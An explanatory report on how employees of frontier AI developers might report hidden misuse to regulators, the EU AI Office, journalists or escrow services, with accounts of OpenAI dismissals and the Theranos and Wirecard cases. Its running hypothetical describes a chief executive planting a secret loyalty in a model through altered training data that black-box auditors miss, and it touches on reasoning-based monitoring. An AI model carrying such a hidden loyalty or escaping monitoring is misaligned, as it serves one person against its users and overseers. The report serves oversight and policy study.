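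Ganz and Koch report that the Attorney General's office has announced it is hiring an AI expert. An expert could explain what the training examples might do. The expert would find it much harder to confirm that the examples had produced a secret loyalty, because auditors who could study only a model's inputs and outputs missed even the narrow loyalties that Lamerton and Roger built. The office would need the company's training records and legal grounds to demand them.

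Federal agencies have stronger powers, but each can use them only within its own area. The SEC can investigate whether the company lied to investors, and the FBI can investigate a break-in at a rival. The Commerce Department employs AI safety researchers who might understand the engineer's evidence better than either. However, LawAI wrote in early 2026 that no federal authority had established jurisdiction over catastrophic risks from AI. US regulators do have clear authority over car safety. According to AIWI, one insider's safety reports to them contributed to the recall of two million vehicles and led to federal investigations of self-driving technology.

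Which of these recipients a whistleblower approaches first can matter. The SEC pays successful informants a share of the penalties it collects. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, recalled in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that people who go public first can lose the award because the SEC no longer regards their information as new.

In Congress, the majority party usually controls a committee's subpoenas. A member who can't issue a subpoena can still write to the company. Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, but the company's first reply left out the employees' warnings.

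Journalists can't demand records either, and US law generally doesn't protect a source who goes straight to them. Publicity can still change what a company does. AIWI says an employee's resignation and public disclosure helped end a censored search engine that Google was secretly building for China. A reporter for Transformer who has worked extensively with whistleblowers observed that almost all of them had tried an official channel first. A chief executive may therefore have had months to hide other evidence before a reporter sees any.

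Independent evaluators are best placed to understand a report, but the company decides what they can examine. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that employees may fear breaching their confidentiality agreements by talking to outside reviewers. Its suggested remedies include private interviews and a clear explanation from management of what staff may share. If the report is about the chief executive, private interviews could work well, but the explanation would be less useful because the chief executive could decide what it permits.

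Evaluators also risk losing access to models. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release and took his concerns to the board. OpenAI then removed him from the testing programme for discussing the matter with outsiders. He says the company also made "basically a threat" to METR's access because he had begun working with METR. This is only his account, but an evaluator that depends on access to future models has a reason to avoid a dispute with the developer over one employee's report.

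### How quickly a public warning reached legislators

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months as a researcher, giving up his equity. On Tuesday 8 September he warned on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before the decade is over. Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that by Friday dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but also a few Republicans, had called for urgent action. The reaction was broader than the response to earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff, according to *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg.

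The attention didn't immediately lead to action. House Republican leaders showed no sign of treating the matter as urgent, and the House had only four days of business left before the November election. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

New York's City Council put more direct pressure on the companies. It invited Coxon to testify on 5 October alongside representatives of the major developers, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to appear after the Council's speaker, Julie Menin, warned that they could face subpoenas. The Council subpoenaed SpaceX's AI unit, which hadn't responded. OpenAI and Google planned to send policy staff, and Anthropic planned to send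 the head of a team that tests models for dangerous capabilities. These witnesses can explain company policy but may not know about a project that the chief executive has hidden from them.

Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing ahead irresponsibly. He was describing what people in the industry believe, and his colleagues could confirm it by saying that they believed it too, without releasing confidential documents. His warning didn't depend on proving what any one executive had secretly done, and legislators could respond by proposing rules for the whole industry without deciding whether anyone was guilty.

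If Coxon had instead written that the chief executive had trained a secret loyalty into a model, most of his colleagues could not have confirmed it. The company could have denied it, and he might have faced a defamation suit. Legislators would have needed to see the training data, get evidence of who ordered the change and give the accused a chance to reply. The speed of the response to Coxon is therefore a poor guide to how legislators would handle an accusation against a leader.

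### Why insiders doubt that government would act

AIWI asked employees of frontier developers how confident they were that the government would understand and act on their concerns. Every respondent answered "not confident at all" or "not very confident". One wrote that they wouldn't try to contact the government without knowing the right person or agency. Respondents strongly supported a single dedicated channel.

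AIWI does not appear to have published the number of respondents, which matters a lot when a result is unanimous. If 22% of all employees trusted the government, a random sample of 12 would still unanimously express doubt about one time in twenty (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). With a random sample of 100, unanimous doubt would be that likely only if about 3% of employees trusted the government.

The respondents weren't a random sample either. AIWI first sent separate links for each company through its own network and directly to people it could reach, then added a public call. Employees who already worried about whistleblowing were probably more likely to answer. The survey was fully anonymous, which encourages frank answers but makes it harder to check who gave them. It was still running when Koch described it in summer 2025, before California enacted SB 53 and the EU opened a reporting channel for AI.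 The question asked about understanding and action together, so we can't tell which one respondents doubted more.

These problems make the exact figure unreliable, but the doubts are plausible. Koch asked listeners to imagine someone on an interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, trying to explain a problem they only partly understood to an attorney general. An engineer who expects to fail at this has little reason to take the risk, even if the attorney general's office could help.

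AIWI has since begun a more careful survey with Coventry University, covering employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI says it recruits through verified entry points, includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and removes inconsistent responses. It plans to publish a report, which would be much more useful if it included the number of people who answered each question.

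### The European route

The EU Whistleblower Directive, a 2019 law that member states have put into effect through their own legislation, protects people who report a breach of EU law that they learned about through their work. The breach must fall in an area the directive covers, and the person must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true. The directive protects contractors, shareholders, former staff and job applicants as well as employees.

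Nobody has to report internally first, so the engineer could go straight to a public authority. The authority generally has seven days to acknowledge the report and three months to respond, or six in justified cases. The company's internal channel must also acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Member states have to encourage people to use the internal channel first where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the person doesn't fear retaliation.

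Going public is the third stage. The Directive protects whistleblowers who do so in the situations that OpenAI lists in its rules for the EU, such as when an authority has failed to act in time. It also protects a whistleblower who reasonably believes that the authority may be colluding with the wrongdoer. If a company punishes a whistleblower, it has to prove that it did so for reasons other than the report. A confidentiality agreement can't remove these rights.

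From 2 August 2026, the Directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, mainly its rules for high-risk systems, but the proposal didn't change this date. Before that date, the Directive protected people who reported a breach of the Act only if the conduct also broke another law it covered, such as one on product safety or data protection.

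The European AI Office, the Commission's centre for AI, opened its reporting tool in November 2025. Koch had worried that reports would otherwise go to a separate office in each member state, an arrangement he said had worked badly even for simpler matters such as accounting fraud. The tool is for people with a professional connection to an AI provider, including employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can report anonymously in any official EU language. The Office has a separate complaint tool for everyone else (CADE, *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*).

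The AI Office may be the strongest recipient in the table for a report about the hidden alteration. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and require a company to restrict or withdraw one from the European market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $5 billion, the maximum would be $150 million, which is 150 times the largest fine under SB 53. But these powers are only four months old, and it isn't yet clear how well the Office will use them.

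The engineer's report would still have to concern a breach of EU law. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and, when the Office asks, describe how they trained a model. If the company left the altered examples out of that description, the engineer could report the omission without knowing what the examples were for. A chief executive who used an internal model to plan a political campaign would be harder to report, because most of the Act's duties concern models that a company places on the European market.

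An engineer in San Francisco could probably send a report through the tool, and Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might do so if their own government lacks experts. But the engineer probably wouldn't gain the Directive's protection, because it operates through the laws and courts of EU member states, which ordinarily can't stop a Californian employer from dismissing a Californian employee. California's general law doesn't clearly help, because it covers breaches of federal, state and local rules, not European ones. Federal trade-secrets law protects people who confidentially give a secret to an American official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, but it doesn't cover giving one to a foreign official. The engineer's safest course would be to consult a lawyer, then send an anonymous tip that directs the AI Office to the right records without attaching any company files.

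A report can also fail because a government benefits from the misuse. Suppose the chief executive lets the president's staff use the altered model to weaken the opposition, and the president promises to veto the bill to break up the company. A federal agency that answers to the president might suppress the engineer's report or tell the chief executive about it. SB 53 might not help, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The engineer would do better to approach someone the president doesn't control, such as a state attorney general, an opposition member of Congress or a journalist. A foreign regulator would be independent too, but the government could accuse the engineer of passing secrets to a foreign power.

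### Support groups

About half of the respondents to AIWI's first survey had little confidence that they could judge whether something was a serious risk. A senior safety employee at one developer told AIWI that this was an extremely high barrier to speaking up. More than 90% of respondents couldn't name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.

AIWI, then called OAISIS, launched Third Opinion in late 2024 to help AI employees evaluate their concerns. According to OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments*, an employee sends an anonymous question without naming their company or sharing confidential information. AIWI helps them refine it, finds independent experts and passes back their answers. If the employee is still worried, AIWI can introduce them to a free lawyer. The experts may then help the lawyer understand the technical evidence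 under legal privilege, which keeps the discussion confidential.

An engineer could ask an outside expert whether there is a legitimate reason to train a model to protect one person's interests. The expert might reply that researchers do this to study secret loyalties, and suggest what documentation such a project would normally have. The engineer could then look for it. But the expert can't examine the data without receiving confidential information, and a very detailed question might reveal the project and the person asking.

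Other groups, such as the Signals Network and the Government Accountability Project, offer legal help, and some insiders can also get counselling or money for legal costs. None of these groups can order a company to hand over its records, but they can help the engineer choose a recipient who can. They can also help the engineer avoid going to the wrong recipient first and losing legal protection as a result.

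### Holding reports until they match

If a company compartmentalises its work, several employees may each hold only one piece of the evidence. Information escrow can bring those pieces together without anyone having to speak first. Psst, a nonprofit for insiders in technology companies and government, runs an online "safe" for this purpose, with software designed by Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab.

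In the process ASML's *Selfhood in the Shadows* describes, a whistleblower submits a disclosure and the system checks that they belong to the organisation. The system then encrypts and stores the disclosure, and unlocks it only when enough others arrive about the same company and subject. According to AIWI, Psst's lawyers then ask each person whether they want advice on going forward together. Someone who doesn't want to wait can speak to a lawyer immediately.

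Suppose the odds that a company has a hidden project are 1 to 1,000. A data engineer finds odd training examples, a tester finds that someone has removed a check, and an operations engineer finds a training run missing from the log. Each discovery is ten times as likely if there is a hidden project as if there isn't, and the three are otherwise independent. One discovery raises the probability of a hidden project to only about 1%, but all three together raise it to 50%, which is high enough that a regulator should investigate.

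Escrow also reduces the risk of speaking, because nobody has to act alone. This advantage has to be large enough to make up for the need for a second report. Suppose four people each hold a piece of the evidence, and each has a 5% chance of reporting openly. The chance of at least one report is then about 19%. If each instead has a 30% chance of using an escrow that needs two matching reports, the chance of a match is about 35%. But if each has only a 10% chance of using it, the chance of a match falls to about 5%, which is worse than open reporting.

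Whether people use Psst's service depends on trust. *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025) reported that in August 2025 Psst's employees were still matching reports themselves while it developed an algorithm to do so. Depositors therefore had to trust the staff as well as the encryption. TIME notes that employers can monitor workers' phones and computers and use AI to look for unusual behaviour, so an engineer who visited the service on a company laptop might reveal their interest before depositing anything.

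The system also fails if related reports don't look alike. People who each know only part of a plan are especially likely to describe it differently. The data engineer might report a problem with training data, the tester a weak safety test and the operations engineer a security lapse. Unless the system matches these as the same subject, all three reports could stay locked. Broader categories would produce more matches, but would also group people with unrelated concerns.

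Leaders might try to trigger a match to find out whether anyone had reported them. One of the chief executive's five engineers could pass the identity check under their real name, deposit a false report about the altered model and wait to see if it matched another. Psst could limit the damage by having its lawyers speak to each person separately and by revealing no names without consent. But learning that a match existed would still warn the chief executive that someone had noticed.

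If the chief executive has compartmentalised the project so well that only one person outside it ever finds a trace, no second report will arrive. That person would have to stop waiting for one and take the evidence to a lawyer, a regulator or a reporter alone.

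## What has happened to AI employees who raised concerns

Anyone deciding whether to go alone to a regulator or a reporter with evidence will look at what happened to colleagues who spoke up. Several AI employees have lost their jobs after raising concerns or working closely with outside safety researchers. The best-documented cases are at OpenAI and involve security, the monitoring of models and a planned product. None of these employees exposed leaders secretly using AI for their own ends. OpenAI gave other reasons for each dismissal, and outsiders have had little way to check them.

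### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently. Balesni was also trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models "monitorable". Developers can often detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works, but some new designs could make this impossible. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is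 safe enough to use.

OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its rules on information, but it has not said publicly what the violations were. Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to Nolan. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says that the company suspected leaks of model designs to an outside expert. Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. None of these reports reveals what anyone wrote to Greenblatt.

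Someone leaking secrets might well use disappearing messages, but so might someone who uses them for all private conversations or who fears leaks, as Sutskever did when he sent his memo about Altman. The setting also deletes any messages that might have cleared an innocent person.

Korbak says he learned at a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. By his account, OpenAI told him orally, but never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI hasn't publicly linked the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation.

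Wang says OpenAI made a different accusation against her, that she had accessed an executive's email. In her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she no longer needed it and asked them to. The executive's messages appeared mixed with her own. She says she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes. OpenAI's records should show whether she asked IT to remove her access and when she reported the mistake.

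Balesni wrote that he believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. He says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, kept his managers informed, and coordinated the work with board members and senior executives. If so, several people at the top of the company know how much of the work they approved, but none appears to have disclosed this publicly.

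In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October, Korbak and the two other researchers denied leaking information for an article in The Information about a supposedly less monitorable design for OpenAI's models. They said the article had undermined their work. They had also heard rumours about a shared memo at board level, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them. They asked the company to say clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Altman had promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and the researchers feared OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to back out of that promise.

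OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. It also denied abandoning its safety commitment, NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports.

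The two sides disagree most directly about whether the rules were clear. Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow the ones in place at the time. Both sides could be partly right, since OpenAI may have had a clear general rule against sharing secrets but not yet decided what METR could see. If Korbak broke the rule in good faith, a warning would seem more fitting than dismissal, unless OpenAI has evidence of something worse.

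The timing added to the suspicion, because two days before news of the dismissals, the *New York Times* had reported that OpenAI's executives rejected warnings from two employees before the Hugging Face breach. Nobody has shown a connection, and a thorough investigation of the three dismissed employees would probably have begun before that article appeared.

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Altman about the dismissal of "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason to fire them. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. The letter contained 11 sets of questions and set a deadline of 13 November. As members of the House minority,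 the signatories couldn't compel an answer. As of early December, OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a reply, and none of the three researchers appears to have sued. The lack of a lawsuit after two months means little, because former employees usually have much longer to sue.

Nolan reports that California's Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI in the same week as the dismissals, as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks from its models. The Federal Trade Commission also opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither inquiry is about the dismissals, but investigators in both could demand records of the investigation that Korbak and Balesni worked on.

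### Why the law may not have protected them

When the news broke, Casar wrote that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI had no firm opinion on whether the dismissals were right because he didn't know what the researchers had shared or with whom. But the reports suggested that they had disclosed information to outside AI safety organisations. California's whistleblower law generally doesn't cover such disclosures, and Bullock knew of no other law that would protect the researchers.

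Bullock also thought the law probably shouldn't protect such disclosures. A good reason for this view is that public authorities have legal duties and can be held to account for misusing what they receive, whereas anyone can found a safety organisation, including a rival or a foreign government. But legislators could protect confidential disclosures to a short list of approved evaluators who have a legal duty to keep the information secret. That would answer most of the objection, provided the companies didn't choose the evaluators.

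The researchers' defence complicates their status as whistleblowers. They say that they did their jobs and, according to the lawmakers' letter, that they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI. If that is true, they may not have reported any wrongdoing to METR or Greenblatt, in which case a law that protects reports would not cover those conversations.

A stronger legal claim would concern what they had told people inside OpenAI. The researchers allege that the company punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outsiders. If one of them had reported a suspected breach of the law to a manager and was dismissed partly because of it, California's general law could apply even if OpenAI also had a confidentiality complaint. Disagreeing with executives about how models should reason isn't a report of illegal conduct, unless the company had made a legally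 binding promise on the subject.

### Two earlier dismissals

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much more capable than people. OpenAI fired him in 2024. The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reported that the company accused him of leaking information. He later gave his own account on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, which Mowshowitz summarised.

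Aschenbrenner said he had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. He shared it with colleagues and some of the company's leaders. After a security incident, he gave it to members of the board as well, and he said he received a formal warning for this. He had also refused to sign the November 2023 staff letter calling on the directors to resign. He said the company questioned him about his views on safety and his team's "loyalty" before dismissing him.

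He said the alleged leak was a document about future safety and security measures that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying the company told him that it was firing him instead of warning him "because of the security memo". OpenAI told the *New York Times* in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and it disputed his description of its security.

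Aschenbrenner and OpenAI agree that he raised security concerns and that the company dismissed him, but they disagree about whether his warning to the board caused the dismissal. The statement about the memo that he attributes to OpenAI would be strong evidence of retaliation if OpenAI made it, regardless of what he sent to the outside researchers. No recording or letter has confirmed the statement.

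Two years later Balesni defended himself in nearly the same way, saying that he had shared material for safety work and removed the sensitive parts. The resemblance could mean that OpenAI enforces a vague rule mainly against people it finds troublesome, or that safety researchers keep misjudging what they may share. Either way, OpenAI hadn't made the limits clear enough to prevent a repeat of the dispute.

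In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to release AI erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, and she called the allegation "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. Her opposition to the product doesn't show that the complaint was invented, and an employer can't ignore a complaint because its subject is a critic. But the evidence in such a case is normally private to protect both people, so the public knows only that their accounts conflict.

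### How to tell a pretext from a real breach

A developer has good reason to punish people who give away its secrets. In October 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met, according to Free Press Journal. But rules against leaking also give leaders a respectable reason to dismiss almost anyone who exposes them. If the engineer in the hypothetical gave a few of the altered training examples to an outside evaluator, the chief executive could dismiss the engineer for leaking without inventing a reason.

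A leader could also search for a breach to use against a critic. Suppose 40% of a company's researchers have broken some rule on information in the past year, perhaps by describing an unpublished result to a friend at another company. If the chief executive ordered a search of five critics' messages, the chance of finding at least one breach would be about 92% (1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92). The company could then fire a critic for a breach it could prove in court. The criticism would still be the reason the critic lost their job, since most of the other people who broke the rule would never be investigated.

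Proving that an employee broke a rule doesn't prove that the company dismissed them for it. Other evidence could show why they were dismissed, but the company controls most of it.

| Evidence | What it could show | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The messages and files the employee shared | Whether anything confidential left the company | The company, the recipient and perhaps the employee |
| The rules and approvals in force at the time | Whether the employee had permission | Mainly the company |
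| How the company treated others who did the same | Whether it enforced the rule selectively | The company |
| Messages among those who decided on the dismissal | Whether they wanted to punish the employee for speaking | The company |

An employee who loses access to company systems on the day of dismissal can't retrieve the email in which a manager approved a meeting, and copying it beforehand might have been a further breach. The company may have honest reasons for saying little, such as protecting other staff, preparing for a lawsuit or not wanting to reveal the secret again. But a company with no real evidence would probably say equally little, so OpenAI's brief statements about the three researchers are almost no help in judging whether it had real evidence against them.

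A lawsuit can force an employer to hand over its messages and make its executives answer questions under oath. A former xAI engineer went to court in June 2026, though the claims are allegations until proven. Much of what the public knows about the 2023 complaints against Altman came from testimony in Musk's lawsuit, more than two years after the events. That is far too slow to stop the release of an altered model, and a contract requiring private arbitration may keep the evidence secret even then.

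A faster remedy would be an independent review before a company dismisses anyone who has recently accused a senior leader. An outside lawyer, appointed by directors whom the accusation doesn't involve, could read the messages, ask how the company had treated similar breaches, and suspend the employee's access in the meantime if there was a real danger of leaks. The lawyer could then publish a conclusion without revealing the secrets. Some employees who expected to be fired would make an accusation to gain time, but a limit of two or three weeks would keep the delay short. At OpenAI, the oversight bodies that received the researchers' letter could still ask for such a review after the fact.

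Clearer rules would help too. If OpenAI had had a written list of what its technical contact could tell METR, Korbak could have followed it, and an outside lawyer could check his messages against it. But a company could write the list so narrowly that staff could discuss almost nothing with evaluators. Safety researchers would then be better protected against unexpected dismissal but less able to get help understanding what they had found.

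### Why AI careers are easy to threaten

Wang wrote that the dismissals meant anyone at OpenAI who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". Her warning may frighten staff even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three, because employees who don't know what the offence was can't tell whether they have committed it.

The threat is stronger because few employers do this kind of work. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and researchers who want to study the newest models before release usually have to work for one of those companies or for an organisation they give access to. The dismissed researchers' careers show how small the field is. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak worked at Anthropic, Balesni helped found Apollo Research, and Wang led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

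Suppose a good researcher applies to five developers and has a 60% chance of an offer from each. The chance of at least one offer is about 99%. If a reputation for leaking cuts each chance to 20%, the chance of at least one offer falls to about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). In an ordinary industry with thirty suitable employers, a 20% chance at each would still give an overall chance above 99%. A suspected leaker's real chances are probably worse than 67%, because the five developers hear the same rumours and their decisions aren't independent.

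An accusation of mishandling secrets is especially damaging. A competitor might gladly hire someone who had quarrelled with a rival's chief executive about safety, but it has its own secrets to protect and may hesitate to hire someone accused of mishandling a rival's. The accusation can also hurt a person's chances at nonprofit evaluators, which depend on developers for access to models. OpenAI announced only a general reason, so the researchers can't point to a minor offence and ask a future employer to judge it.

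Skilled AI researchers are in great demand, and California law generally lets people leave for a competitor. Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm after he was fired, so dismissal need not ruin a career. But he had become famous for his writing about AI, and an engineer who maintains training data would have fewer alternatives.

Someone on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. A whistleblower dismissed from their job might then have to look for a lawyer, a new job and perhaps a school for their children in another country, all at the same time. They could also lose unvested shares when they most need money. A chief executive choosing staff for a secret project could prefer people who depend on a visa or are close to a large vesting date, since they would risk the most by reporting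 it.

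## How employees exposed fraud at Theranos and Wirecard

Nobody has yet exposed a frontier developer's leaders for secretly misusing AI, so the closest evidence of how such a case might unfold comes from other industries. Theranos was a Californian start-up that claimed to have reinvented the blood test. Wirecard was a German payments company that reported huge revenues from business that prosecutors say didn't exist. At both companies, employees noticed something wrong years before the collapse and reported it to the people in charge, including executives who have since been convicted of running the fraud or accused of it by prosecutors.

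### What laboratory staff saw at Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and promised a device the size of a small printer that could run any standard blood test on a few drops from a finger. She and Sunny Balwani, the company's president and her romantic partner, raised more than $800 million from investors, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023). The device could never run more than 12 types of test. Theranos used other manufacturers' machines for most of the tests it offered in Walgreens pharmacies, without telling investors. Holmes also falsely told them that the US military was using the device to treat wounded soldiers.

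Theranos kept its teams apart, and even senior staff lacked some information. Adam Rosendorff, who directed the clinical laboratory, testified that colleagues had left him off some emails about worrying test results that Holmes and Balwani received, according to ABC17 News' *Former lab director who helped reporter break Theranos story*. But Theranos couldn't hide poor results from the people who ran the tests. In August 2013, Rosendorff emailed Holmes that the device wasn't ready for its launch at Walgreens, MassDevice reported. He also told her in person that he doubted the accuracy of three tests. She replied that the laboratory could use conventional machines when necessary. Nine days before the launch, staff had not validated any of the planned tests for use on patients. Theranos went ahead with the launch in September, at first only for friends and family.

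Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, two recent graduates, joined Theranos that autumn. Cheung's job as a laboratory assistant involved quality control. Before using a machine on patients' blood, staff test a control sample whose correct result they know. If the machine gets it wrong, it should not be used. Cheung testified that employees frequently deleted up to two of the six data points in a test to get the result they wanted, according to BioSpace's *Elizabeth Holmes Trial*.

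Suppose the correct result is 100, and a machine passes if its average reading is between 90 and 110. Readings of 98, 99, 101, 102, 60 and 70 average about 88, so the machine fails. Without the two lowest, they average 100, and it passes. A junior employee could see that dropping those two readings was wrong without knowing how the device worked or what Holmes had told investors.

### The complaints and the replies

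In 2014, Shultz anonymously emailed New York officials who ran a programme for checking laboratories' accuracy. He complained that Theranos had doctored research and ignored failed quality checks, according to Longreads (2016). He also warned his grandfather George Shultz, a former US secretary of state who sat on Theranos's board.

The younger Shultz then emailed Holmes under his own name. Balwani sent him a reply that the *Wall Street Journal* called "blistering". It belittled Shultz's grasp of basic mathematics and laboratory science, according to Dark Daily. Shultz quit soon afterwards, having worked at Theranos for eight months.

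Cheung took her concerns to Balwani. She testified that he asked, "What makes you think you're qualified to make these calls?" He also told her to process patients' samples "without question" if she wanted to keep her job, MassDevice reported. She and Tyler Shultz later had dinner with George Shultz and told him what they had seen, but he still trusted Holmes. By then, according to Fox Business' *Elizabeth Holmes trial*, colleagues, managers, a top executive and a director had all rebuffed Cheung.

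Balwani had some reason to question the qualifications of two people in their first jobs, but he would have had none to question those of Rosendorff, a qualified pathologist who was legally responsible for the laboratory. Rosendorff's warnings didn't stop the company either. According to Dark Daily, he eventually asked Balwani to take his name off the laboratory's licence so that he wouldn't be liable for its problems.

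George Shultz had the authority to ask for an investigation, and he had heard from two witnesses, one of them his grandson. But he was a diplomat and economist with no training in laboratory medicine, and he relied on Holmes to tell him whether the complaints made sense. He could have asked an independent laboratory to repeat some of the tests. Even if the whole board had turned against Holmes, she would still have controlled most of the shareholder votes.

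### How the reports reached people who could act

All three witnesses had left by the end of 2014. Rosendorff had forwarded work emails to his personal account and considered suing under a US law that lets private citizens bring fraud claims on the government's behalf. Instead he became a source for John Carreyrou, an investigative reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*. Cheung and Tyler Shultz also spoke to Carreyrou.

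When Theranos learned of his reporting in 2015, Holmes and Balwani tried to find out who had talked. Prosecutors later filed 180 of their text messages in court, including some about the hunt for the whistleblower, Dark Daily reported. Theranos hired David Boies, one of the best-known trial lawyers in the United States. A man waited in a car all day at Cheung's new workplace to hand her a letter from Boies accusing her of taking trade secrets, according to BNN Bloomberg (2021). Private investigators followed her and Shultz. Theranos's lawyers confronted Shultz at his grandfather's house, and he and his parents spent more than $400,000 on legal fees.

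Holmes testified that the company threatened Cheung only to protect its trade secrets, according to Dark Daily. She also conceded that Cheung had been right about the technology.

Despite the threats, Cheung reported Theranos in September 2015 to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that regulates medical laboratories. Its inspectors arrived that month, before Carreyrou's first article made the problem public on 15 October.

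The board still supported Holmes. On 1 November she sent the directors material the company had prepared for shareholders. One director praised her team's work and asked whether directors could share the material to calm people down.

CMS inspectors could enter the laboratory, demand records and withdraw its licence, powers that neither Carreyrou nor the directors had used. In January 2016, the agency announced that the laboratory posed "immediate jeopardy to patient health and safety". CMS rejected Theranos's 12 February response as not credible, partly because inspectors could not find the quality-control data that Theranos said was in two sections of an exhibit.

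Kingshuk Das, who became laboratory director that March, voided every test that Theranos had run on its own device in 2014 and 2015. He testified that when he told Holmes the instruments had not worked properly "from the very beginning", she blamed quality control. According to Dark Daily, doctors received corrected reports for an estimated 50,000 to 60,000 results. In July 2016, CMS banned Holmes for two years from running a laboratory. Theranos closed in 2018.

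In January 2022, a jury convicted Holmes on four of 11 counts, all for deceiving investors. It didn't convict her of defrauding patients, although the employees' complaints had mostly been about patients' results. Another jury convicted Balwani on all 12 counts that July, according to Dark Daily. Holmes received a sentence of just over 11 years and Balwani one of nearly 13. An appeals court upheld both convictions in 2025. Holmes asked the Trump administration to commute her sentence when she had almost six years left to serve, according to ABC News' *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence* (2026). She has approval to move to a halfway house in August 2027, according to Faheid's *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year* (2026).

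### Wirecard and the inquiry in Singapore

Wirecard processed card payments for shops and websites. It said much of its profit came from three partner companies in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, which supposedly handled payments for it in places where it had no licence. In 2016, an employee of EY, Wirecard's auditor, warned that senior Wirecard managers might have committed fraud in connection with an acquisition in India, and that one of them had tried to bribe an EY auditor. An inquiry followed but ended in 2018 without settling the allegations. EY continued to approve Wirecard's accounts.

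According to Silicon Canals, Pav Gill joined Wirecard's Singapore office on 18 September 2017 as its first head of legal for Asia-Pacific, a region of 13 markets. He reported to headquarters near Munich. Within months, two employees told him that colleagues were falsifying the accounts. Gill described what followed in a 2021 *Financial Times* interview, republished by the NZ Herald.

The inquiry, code-named Project Tiger, focused on Edo Kurniawan, a young finance manager. Daniel Steinhoff, a lawyer responsible for compliance at headquarters, authorised the team to copy Kurniawan's inbox. Gill said nothing would have happened without this permission. The emails showed staff sending themselves other companies' logos and faking contracts and invoices. They also contained evidence of invented customers, though Gill didn't yet suspect the whole company was involved.

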